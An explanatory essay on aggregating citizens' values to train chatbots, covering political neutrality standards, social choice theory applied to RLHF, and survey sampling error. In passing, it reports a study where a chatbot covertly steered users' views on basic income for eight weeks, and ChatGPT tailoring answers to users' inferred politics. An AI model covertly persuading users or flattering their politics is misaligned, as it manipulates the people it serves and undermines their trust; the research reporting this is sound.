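# Whether AI Systems Trained on Citizens' Aggregated Values Can Avoid Encoding a Single Ideology

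## What is being asked, and how public values get into a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to produce text from a very large amount of writing. Its developer then trains it further to favour some kinds of answer over others. This further training depends on choices about values, which the developer's staff usually make. Some developers and researchers propose asking a sample of the public instead. They hope that a system trained on many citizens' answers would serve people of different politics better than one trained on the judgement of a few employees. One obvious worry is that pooling the public's answers might only replace the company's outlook with that of the majority.

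### One question and the ways to answer it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income (UBI) would help the economy. A UBI is a regular government payment to every adult, whether or not they work. American pollsters have described it as about $1,000 a month.

The chatbot could take a side. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on how models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, gives two opposing answers of this kind. One begins "Governments should implement UBI" and cites a pilot scheme in Finland. The other begins "Governments should not implement UBI" and cites lost labour and the cost to the treasury. Either would sound reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

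A balanced answer presents both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed format for this, with one short paragraph from each side, then a sentence acknowledging that there are trade-offs and that reasonable people disagree.

A proportional answer is odder, because the proportions show up only across many conversations. If 45 of every 100 adults think a basic income would help and 55 think it would not, a proportional model answers "yes" in about 45 of every 100 conversations when asked whether it would, and "no" in the rest.

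Finally, the chatbot could abstain. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes flat refusal from avoidance, where the model gives related information, such as what a basic income is, without answering the question. Avoidance can still imply a position. In the paper's example, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and a reply that only reports the current share can read as an endorsement of it.

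Which of these answers a chatbot gives can considerably affect what its users end up thinking. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on basic income with 3,160 registered voters. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping arguments against each person's view of basic income into related conversations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In terms of a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from lack of opportunity, since 40% of the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, but a user who asks about basic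 income directly provides that opportunity. The 21 points are probably near the most that one answer could achieve, since the chatbot was instructed to persuade and the researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have settled views.

### What would count as an ideology

An ideology is a set of connected political positions, where knowing some of them lets one predict the others. A chatbot has an ideology if knowing that it always favours a basic income lets an observer guess its answers on gun control, carbon taxes and deportation. Without that connection, its support for a basic income is only an opinion on one issue.

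People's opinions on different issues are only loosely related. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, drawn from a list of 20, and found that the answers varied most along an axis from liberal to conservative. But views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to that axis, and many people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

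So a model can be slanted on every issue and still have no single ideology. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes close to this in the same data. Liberals approved of its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and basic income, while conservatives approved more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The difference nearly vanished when averaged over the 20 issues. But a balanced average does little for an opponent of abortion who wants a fair hearing on that issue, which is why most researchers ask for more than the absence of an overall lean.

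Perfect neutrality is too much to ask for. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate centre is a position like any other and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers can only approximate it. Anyone asking for neutrality therefore still has to say which approximation they mean.

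### Four standards

Three of the standards in common use come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The fourth is more recent and depends on what people on each side of a dispute think of a model's answer.

A model can include every reasonable answer to a question in its response. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of acceptable ideas. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and too generous a standard produces false balance, where a poorly supported view is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

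Under distributional alignment, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents. It is awkward for a public chatbot, because the model repeats a harmful view as often as people hold it, and nobody has settled which population a chatbot with users everywhere should match.

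*Adapting to the user's view.* A steerable model can be given a perspective and answer faithfully from within it. Commercial chatbots already do something similar without being asked. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers shifted to suit the politics it had inferred. Without such statements, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. A shift in answers does not show that they represent a perspective faithfully, however. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can react strongly to a group's label and still caricature the group, so a proper test needs independent evidence of what its members think.

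Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. The answer to a controversial question should be one that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair inclusion of their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. The standard depends heavily on the wording of the survey question, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" People can say yes without liking the text best. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view, under which the parties to a dispute need only agree that the article states their positions accurately.

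In their 2026 study, Stray and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They first discard every answer for which another answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of the answer. Without the first step, they could end up choosing a refusal that both sides dislike equally.

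The researchers then tested it with eight answers to each of 200 questions, scoring approval from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). An answer written from the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals, while its liberal counterpart scored 0.75 with liberals and 0.47 with conservatives. The two-paragraph balanced answer scored 0.68 and 0.69 with the two groups, and it was the answer of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. A score of 0.68 is a little below "agree" on a five-point scale; it doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. The main figures measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", not responses to Stray's original question about fair representation. The researchers also asked about fairness and inclusion, and found that the ratings moved closely together.

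Stray's approach also has a line-drawing problem, because somebody must decide which groups count as sides. He would decide by how many people hold a position or how much is at stake for them, and he thinks surveys could handle perhaps three to five groups per question. He also expects that no answer to some questions will win broad approval. He suggests, for example, that the best available text on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side.

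A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The table applies them to the basic-income question, assuming for illustration that 45% of the public think the policy would help and 55% think it would not.

| Chatbot's reply | Range of reasonable views | Population's split | User's own view | Equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Fails | Fails | Supporters only | Fails |
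| "Yes" in 45 conversations out of 100 | Fails each time | Meets | Only by luck | Fails |
| "Yes" to supporters, "no" to opponents | Fails | Meets, if users mirror the public | Meets | Fails |
| One paragraph for each side | Meets, if two views cover the field | Fails | Fails | Comes closest |
| Refusal | Fails | Fails | Fails | Perhaps equal, but low |

The proportional chatbot is fair only in aggregate, though it sounds democratic. Each user gets a one-sided answer, and 45 in 100 get the one that most of the public rejects.

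Even the statistics can mislead. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that also applies here. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour a basic income, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall support of 50% exactly right, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

Adding a perspective to an answer always helps it cover the range of views, but it can also lower approval, because the text gets longer and some readers object to the addition itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer from their own side. The format was the same as for every other issue, and Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to disapproval of including the other side at all.

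### How an AI should behave, and what people think about politics

The public can be asked about two different things, behaviour preferences and political opinions. Behaviour preferences are what people want an AI to do, such as presenting both sides of an issue. Political opinions are what people think about public questions, such as taxation or abortion. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how language models influence their users' views, uses survey items of both kinds. One is about whether users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is. Another is about whether the government should pay public university tuition for students who could not otherwise afford it.

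People who disagree about politics can still agree about how a model should behave. The approval scores above are the best evidence of this. Supporters and opponents of the same policy gave the same balanced text nearly the same scores, and moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer lowered approval by less than 10% on average. But one participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers responded that "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

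The distinction between preferences about a model's behaviour and political opinions affects how to read any experiment in this field. If a cross-section of citizens agrees that a chatbot should be even-handed, the researchers have found a shared preference about behaviour, but no evidence that they could merge those citizens' views on taxation. Agreement on the rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it evenly, because a model instructed to present both sides still has to select the arguments, and any leaning it acquired earlier can influence the selection. Training on political opinions carries a different risk. If 55% of citizens oppose a basic income and the developer trains the model on the majority answer, the model will give that answer, and the same will happen with every other issue on the questionnaire.

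Behaviour preferences and political opinions are not always easy to separate. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, a news article from January 2024, observes that a developer can train a chatbot to "respect human life" and must still decide how it handles abortion. The principle looks like a behaviour preference, but many people would read a political opinion into it.

Appeals to the public often rest on a philosophical argument. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposes that designers look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory to put into machines. He gives two reasons. First, no existing theory is likely to capture the whole truth about morality. Second, even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument would still leave some people unconvinced,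 so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them.

Gabriel sketches three routes to such principles. The first looks for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people endorse for different reasons, and he thinks human rights are the most promising candidate. The second, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, asks what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third adds up individual views through voting or some other procedure. Training on citizens' answers mostly follows this third route, although critics doubt that any procedure is fair in itself. In the consensus route, people need to agree only on principles for a particular subject and may still disagree about everything else. This describes agreement on how a chatbot should behave rather well, but not agreement on a basic income.

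### From a population to a trained model

Whichever kind of question the public is asked, its answers reach the model through the same steps: choose a population, draw a sample, collect answers, aggregate them, train the model, and measure the result. An ideology can enter or be lost at any step.

The population might be the adults of one country, the users of one product, or everyone the system affects. The choice matters because the average view of a basic income among all Americans and the average among Americans under 30 are different targets, even when both come from the same survey. The sample is the people who actually take part. Stray and colleagues, for instance, recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants, so their findings about "Americans" are based on Prolific's members.

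People can answer by filling in a questionnaire, choosing between two chatbot replies, or writing principles in their own words. Each format limits the answers they can give. Wu and Bodhwani note that respondents cannot select a view that is not among the options, so someone who wants a guaranteed income for poor households only cannot say so on a form that offers just "for" and "against."

An aggregation rule then turns the many answers into one result. It may be a majority vote, an average, or a rule that protects smaller groups. Details that seem harmless can affect the result. If a designer gives every viewpoint equal weight and then lists "basic income paid for by a wealth tax" and "basic income paid for by a sales tax" separately, the influence of basic income supporters doubles without anyone changing their mind.

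Developers have four main methods for the training step, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers all of them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer collects questions with the desired answers and adjusts the model until it tends to produce such answers. The examples could be balanced essays or survey responses. A known weakness is that models sometimes learn the form of the examples without the substance. For example, a model might learn to write two paragraphs of equal length but put all the good arguments in one of them.

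In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model combines the raters' choices without a formal vote, but the effect resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. Ziems and colleagues point out that the values raters apply often come from a project manager or from the client who ordered the work.

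Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The chatbot's behaviour still depends just as much on who made the comparisons.

Constitution-based training, which the AI company Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, replaces most of the human comparisons with a constitution, a written list of principles. A language model judges answers against the list, and its judgements supply the reward. Public input is easy to add because citizens can write or vote on the principles. The method suits preferences about behaviour better than political opinions, because a principle such as "present both sides" is short enough to write down, unlike a population's spread of views on 20 issues. But a model, rather than the citizens, interprets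 the principles in each case.

The last step is measurement, and the results depend on the method. A researcher can give the model multiple-choice questions and compare its answers with those of real respondents, using a dataset such as OpinionQA, which is drawn from Pew Research Center surveys, or can have people rate its free-form answers. Even multiple-choice questions allow several measures of a model's opinion: the probability it assigns to each option, the answers it gives over many runs, or the percentages it reports when asked for them. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as interchangeable. A good overall score may also hide the fact that a model leaves out a minority's answer. In one of their examples, a group splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers, and a model gives the same answers 70, 30 and 0% of the time. The usual measure of distance puts the model only 10 points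 off, even though it never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose.

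## What voting theory says about merging many people's values

Training a model on citizens' values requires combining many people's answers into one result. Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, in a field called social choice theory. The problem bears directly on ideology because two aggregation rules can give opposite results from the same citizens' answers, and one common rule can produce a set of positions more uniform than any citizen's.

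### Arrow's theorem and its limits

Majority votes can contradict each other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

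In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that neither majority voting nor any other rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can satisfy four conditions at once. The rule must produce a group ranking for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how people order those two. Finally, no single person's ranking may always decide the result.

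*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF, along with a related one by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a rule that accepts any rankings and respects unanimous preferences can guarantee at most one person the final say over a choice of their own. A developer therefore can't promise every citizen such a say and also always follow what everyone agrees on.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that public input is hopeless, because which conditions matter depends on the decision being made. The theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but a rule may still work well for the combinations that actually occur. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. The theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel.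 It therefore doesn't cover a survey that asks people to rate answers from 0 to 1, though ratings are hard to compare because people use scales differently.

Majority cycles cannot occur if every possible answer has a place on a line from left to right and each person likes answers less the further they lie from their own position. In that case, the favourite answer of the person in the middle beats every other. The more neatly the public's values fit this ideological line, the easier they are to merge. The result would still be a single outlook, though a moderate one.

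A chatbot is in one respect a harder case than an election, because an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot could give endlessly many answers and each rater sees only a few pairs of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under its statistical model of preferences, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of possible responses grows. This is less damaging than it sounds, because one response can still beat all the others when the cycle is further down the list.

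All of these problems come from disagreement. The choice of rule matters a lot on divisive issues such as taxation or abortion, but hardly matters when nearly everyone agrees. For example, if nearly everyone wants a chatbot to present both sides, most rules will produce that answer.

### How RLHF counts votes

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a single score u. The standard version assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

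e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

and training looks for the scores that best match all the comparisons at once. The data do not include who made each comparison, so the reward model has to treat a disagreement between two people much as it would treat one person's indecision.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores always rank the answers by Borda count. On a ranked ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for each option placed below it. For pairwise comparisons, the equivalent is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives.

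Maura-Rivero and colleagues show the consequence with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a last, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five put blue first. Fitting the reward model's formula to these rankings gives scores that predict a 58% chance that a person prefers red to blue, when only 40% do.

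Including green changes the winner from blue to red, even though nobody ranks green first. Blue beats red by three votes to two when green is left out, but adding green gives red extra points because every voter ranks red above green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure to respect the majority, but it could be an advantage in a system meant to serve people of different politics. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last. If blue were a partisan answer and red an even-handed one, an advocate of balance would want red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules learned from data, describes RLHF as leaning towards broadly acceptable second choices, a kind of safe average.

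The lean is unreliable, however, because it depends on which drafts the raters compare. Take the basic-income question again, with 55 people in 100 opposed and 45 in favour, and suppose that everyone prefers their own side's answer, then a balanced one, then the other side's. These are the Borda scores:

| Drafts compared | "No" | Balanced | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 110 | 100 | 90 |
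| A second, slightly weaker "yes" added | 165 | 155 | 190 |
| A second, slightly weaker balanced draft added | 165 | 200 | 135 |

People's views are the same in every row, but each row has a different winner. Where there are two drafts, the figures are for the better one. Developers commonly have a model write the drafts, so a model that tends to produce many versions of one side's answer can bias the count before any citizen rates them.

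Raters can also skew the result by misstating their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who want blue can get it by claiming to prefer green to red, which cuts red's score to 4 and raises green's to 5, leaving blue ahead with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters an incentive to do this. Dai and Fleisig think the danger is less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. An organised group rating answers on one well-known issue might still skew the result.

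For the match with the Borda count, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies a more restricted reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. This model can do worse than Borda, because it can score answer A below answer B even when everyone prefers A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a way to fix this by constructing rewards that respect both unanimous preferences and majorities.

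The number of raters per comparison also matters. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF performs so well in practice when it violates almost every standard voting condition. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises part of the answer: RLHF respects majority preferences when a single rater judges each comparison.

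That is less reassuring if only one person judges each pair, because the "majority" on that pair is then one person. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the group of five settles each colour contest. Blue then wins both of its contests 36% of the time, red wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases produce a cycle. The reward model would follow the recorded votes, which would favour red slightly more often than blue.

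A reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, as Dong and colleagues show in a short proof. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of two thirds, then each answer's score would have to be log 2 higher than the score of the answer it beats. The differences around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2. But they must add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the score where it began. The model therefore has to get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

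### A purer platform than anyone holds

So far each example has concerned a single question. An ideology is a pattern across many, and here the simplest rule of all can create one. Three citizens hold these positions:

| | Basic income | Gun control | Carbon tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen A | Left | Left | Right |
| Citizen B | Left | Right | Left |
| Citizen C | Right | Left | Left |
| Majority | Left | Left | Left |

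A developer who trains a chatbot on the majority answer to each question gets a model that takes the left-wing position every time, which none of the three citizens does. Knowing that one of these citizens supports a basic income doesn't help predict their view on gun control, because one of the two supporters is on the left on that question and the other is on the right. The chatbot's positions are perfectly predictable, so it has an ideology in the sense used here, even though the citizens as a group don't.

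The effect grows with the length of the questionnaire. Suppose 55% of citizens hold the left position on each of 20 issues, and their views on different issues are unrelated. The average citizen then takes the left position on 11 issues. The chatbot, which follows the majority on each issue, takes it on all 20, as do only about six people in a million.

Real opinions are correlated, which makes consistent partisans much more common than that. More importantly, the trained model ends up with a single ideology only if the majorities all fall on the same side. If the public leans left on ten issues and right on the other ten, the model has a mixed platform, though it still turns every narrow majority into a settled position.

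Judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory, studies how to merge answers to connected questions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit founded much of the field with an impossibility theorem in 2002. The standard example has the same structure as the table, but its questions are logically linked. Three citizens each support a basic income only if they think it is affordable and would help the economy. The first believes both and supports it. The second thinks it is affordable but would not help, and the third thinks it would help but is unaffordable, so both oppose it. Majorities therefore believe that a basic income is affordable and that it would help, yet a majority opposes it. A chatbot trained on those three majority views would argue for both premises and then reject the conclusion.

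List and Pettit proved that this can happen under any procedure that accepts all consistent sets of opinions, treats all people alike, and treats all propositions alike. The table of three citizens is a milder case, since holding three left positions isn't a contradiction. Both problems arise because the procedure handles one question at a time and ignores how each person's answers fit together. RLHF also ignores this, because raters judge answers to separate prompts and nobody rates the platform as a whole.

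A developer could instead merge whole platforms, for example by choosing the real citizen whose answers are closest on average to everyone else's. In the table, any of the three citizens would qualify. The chatbot would then have a platform that a real person holds, but it would contradict the majority on at least one issue. The developer could also keep the full spread of answers on each question, which some of the training experiments described later attempt.

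### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Breaking a voting condition may or may not do much harm. To measure harm, theorists use distortion, which compares the answer a rule chooses with the best answer available:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the chosen answer.

Utility here means how much a person values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 means that average utility is as high as it could be, and a distortion of 2 means that it is half that. Theorists usually report the distortion for the worst possible population.

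Pairwise comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so some loss is unavoidable. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information mildly annoys them but is very valuable to the poorer students. Because RLHF counts the preferences without weighing their strength, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

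Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They assume that people choose somewhat randomly but are likelier to pick an answer the more they prefer it. A number β sets how decisive people are. When someone values one answer at 1 and another at 0, they choose the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. For the Borda count, and so for RLHF when nothing ties the model to its starting point, distortion is at most

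[ (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β) ]².

This is about 1.17 at β = 1, so the chosen answer is guaranteed to provide at least 85% of the best achievable average utility. At β = 4 it is about 4.3, and the guarantee falls to 23%.

Decisive raters make the guarantee worse because their choices show only which answer they prefer. If people waver when they care little and choose firmly when they care a lot, the percentages also show how strong their preferences are.

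An example modelled on the researchers' proof shows how comparisons can hide a difference in average utility. In it, 17% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 83% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 4, every answer, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though A's average utility is 0.17 and that of each other answer is 0.083. When each person supplies only one comparison, no rule can distinguish A from the other answers.

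Developers also keep the trained model close to the one they started from, so that it doesn't drift into nonsense. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst case then grows exponentially with β. In their example, raters mostly see comparisons involving a popular third answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, so the chatbot gives the one that only a tiny minority likes. The error therefore doesn't always favour the majority. The researchers leave open how bad the worst case can get when the comparisons are drawn from the starting model's own answers, which would be the more natural set-up.

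Low distortion does not guarantee political fairness, because distortion depends only on average utility. If 70% of people value a partisan answer at 1 and 30% value it at 0, its average utility is 0.7, which is higher than that of a balanced answer everyone values at 0.68.

### What each remedy does for a minority of 30%

Suppose 70 people in 100 want a chatbot to answer "no" on basic income, 30 want "yes", and everyone ranks a balanced answer second. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. With one draft of each answer, "no" wins with 140 points, against 100 for the balanced answer and 60 for "yes", so the chatbot gives the answer the minority ranked last.

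Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with maximal lotteries. A lottery here is a set of probabilities with which the chatbot gives each answer. It is maximal if no other lottery would beat it on average in a head-to-head vote. Formally, if the matrix M holds the margins by which people prefer each answer to each other answer, a lottery π is maximal when πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, which is a sensible way to treat a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback approximates the same rule by training a model not to lose on average to any rival in pairwise comparisons.

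Maximal lotteries don't favor an answer because near-copies of it were added, and they satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of maximal lotteries is the square root of the Borda bound. This distortion is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4, and no rule can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person.

But it gives any answer that beats all others a probability of one. In the basic-income case that answer is "no", so the minority still gets nothing, and adding balanced drafts cannot make the balanced answer win, although it could under Borda. When raters vote their political opinions, the change that makes RLHF respect majorities also makes it more reliably partisan. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), both RLHF and Nash learning give everything to one option even when the groups are almost equal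 in size. Choosing a citizen at random and giving that citizen's favourite answer would produce the minority's answer in 30% of conversations. This is the proportional chatbot again, and it would never give the balanced answer, because that is nobody's favourite.

Other methods protect whichever group does worst. MaxMin-RLHF fits separate reward models to groups of raters with similar preferences, then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among several approaches that make the aggregation rule explicit, though not all of them are settled practice.

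The approval scores that Stray and colleagues collected suggest how this would work. A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose the balanced answers, whatever the size of the groups, because they score 0.68 while the conservative answers score only 0.48 among liberals. In a public that is 70% conservative, a majority vote would choose the conservative answers if individuals felt as their group does on average. Averaging the scores would still favor the balanced answers, by about 0.68 to 0.66, because the majority's approval falls only from 0.74 to 0.68 while the minority's rises much more. Averaging would favor the conservative answers only if conservatives made up nearly four fifths of the public or more. Both averaging and the worst-off rule would therefore protect a minority of 30%, provided the developer collects ratings and not just comparisons.

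Without ratings, protecting the worst-off group can go wrong. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a lottery chosen to make its worst result in any group's head-to-head votes as good as possible. In the basic-income example, it picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability and never gives the balanced answer, because every member of each group prefers their own side's answer to the balanced one. The minority's answer is given in half of the conversations, and would be even if the minority were 3% of the public, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a group. Group-aware consensus, a related rule that some developers have applied to principles written by the public, also starts by sorting people into groups.

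Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that does not require sorting people into groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range signals disagreement. The developer can then favour answers whose lowest plausible score is high. They tested it on unlabelled data in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded avoiding harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases, and one version of the cautious method did so in 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so it is not much like a dispute between political camps. Because the method ranks answers by the lowest 1% of scores, a 30% minority would certainly affect an answer's ranking, but a very small group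 of objectors could also push an answer down.

### Majority against minority in two European surveys

A rule for merging values can strike a compromise between serving the majority and serving the outliers. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use a single formula with an adjustable parameter, p. If person i gives a value the position Rᵢ, the group position R is the one that minimises the sum of |Rᵢ − R|^p. At p = 1, which they call utilitarian, the result is the median, the position of the person in the middle. At p = 2 it is the mean. As p rises towards infinity, which they call the egalitarian end, only the distance to the person furthest away matters, and the result settles halfway between the two extremes.

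They tried it on two sets of real data. In 2020, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. The researchers used these answers to estimate how 795 residents ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, protection of nature, and leadership by the municipality. The second set came from the European Values Study, a survey covering 34 countries. The researchers used the share of people who call religion important in their lives to measure each country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". A share above 0.5 means the country prefers religiosity.

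| p | 70% of people say 0, 30% say 1 | Rank of cost-effectiveness, Dutch residents | Religiosity, countries count equally | Religiosity, countries count by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.30 | 2.14 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.31 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Under the utilitarian setting, a minority's view has no effect on the result, whether the minority is 30% or 49%. In the Dutch data, 45% of residents linked the value of leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge. The utilitarian result shows no link between them, while the mean gives a link of 0.45.

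The egalitarian setting moves the result halfway to the minority, but it would move it just as far for a lone dissenter. Among the Dutch residents, the setting reduced the largest gap between any person's ranking and the group's by a third, from three places to two, while the average gap rose by up to 8%. However, all five values tie for third place in the resulting ranking, so a chatbot trained on it would have no partisan slant but also no guidance about what matters.

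The European figures are more troubling. When countries are weighted by population, the utilitarian result favours permissiveness because Germany, France and Britain favour it. Changing the setting to 3 reverses that result, even though nobody's answers have changed. At the egalitarian end, population has no effect, and the result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22).

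## What a sample can and cannot say about a population

The voting examples assume that the developer knows what every citizen thinks. A real developer has answers from perhaps 1,000 people to a limited list of questions, collected over a week or two. The people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Their answers may reveal little about their views on other questions, and they may change their minds by next month. A larger sample would reduce the random error that comes from surveying only some citizens, but it wouldn't fix these other problems.

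### Random error

Suppose researchers pick n people at random, so that everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. If a share p of the population supports a basic income, about 95 of every 100 such surveys will report a figure within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. When opinion is evenly split, this is about 3 points for 1,000 people and about 10 points for a subgroup of 100. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people describe a country of 300 million about as well as a country of 3 million.

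Survey estimates are less precise for small groups because the margin of error depends on how many of the group's own members answer. A group that makes up 4% of the public supplies about 40 of 1,000 respondents, so its margin of error is more than 15 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,000 members of the group, which means surveying 25,000 people unless the researchers recruit extra people from it.

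For a national survey of 5,022 American adults, Pew Research Center (2025) reports a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points for the whole sample, 6.0 for the 512 Black adults and 8.9 for the 211 Asian adults. These margins are larger than the formula for a simple random sample gives because the survey's design and weighting reduce precision. The Asian sample also includes only English speakers, so it leaves out people whose views may differ most from the average.

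This is a problem for aggregation rules that protect the worst-off group, because they depend on the lowest survey result. Suppose a developer surveys 100 people from each of 19 groups, and true support for a policy is 75% in every group. The lowest of the 19 results will be about 67% on average, so one group will seem less supportive than the others when it isn't.

### The questions nobody asked

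A chatbot has to answer far more questions than any survey can include. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats this as a problem in statistical learning. The data are pairs of one issue and one person's preference on it, both drawn at random, with important issues drawn more often. The aggregation rule uses these pairs to choose a whole platform, including answers on issues missing from the sample. The set of platforms it can choose from is called the candidate space. For a language model, this is the set of all patterns of answers that training could produce.

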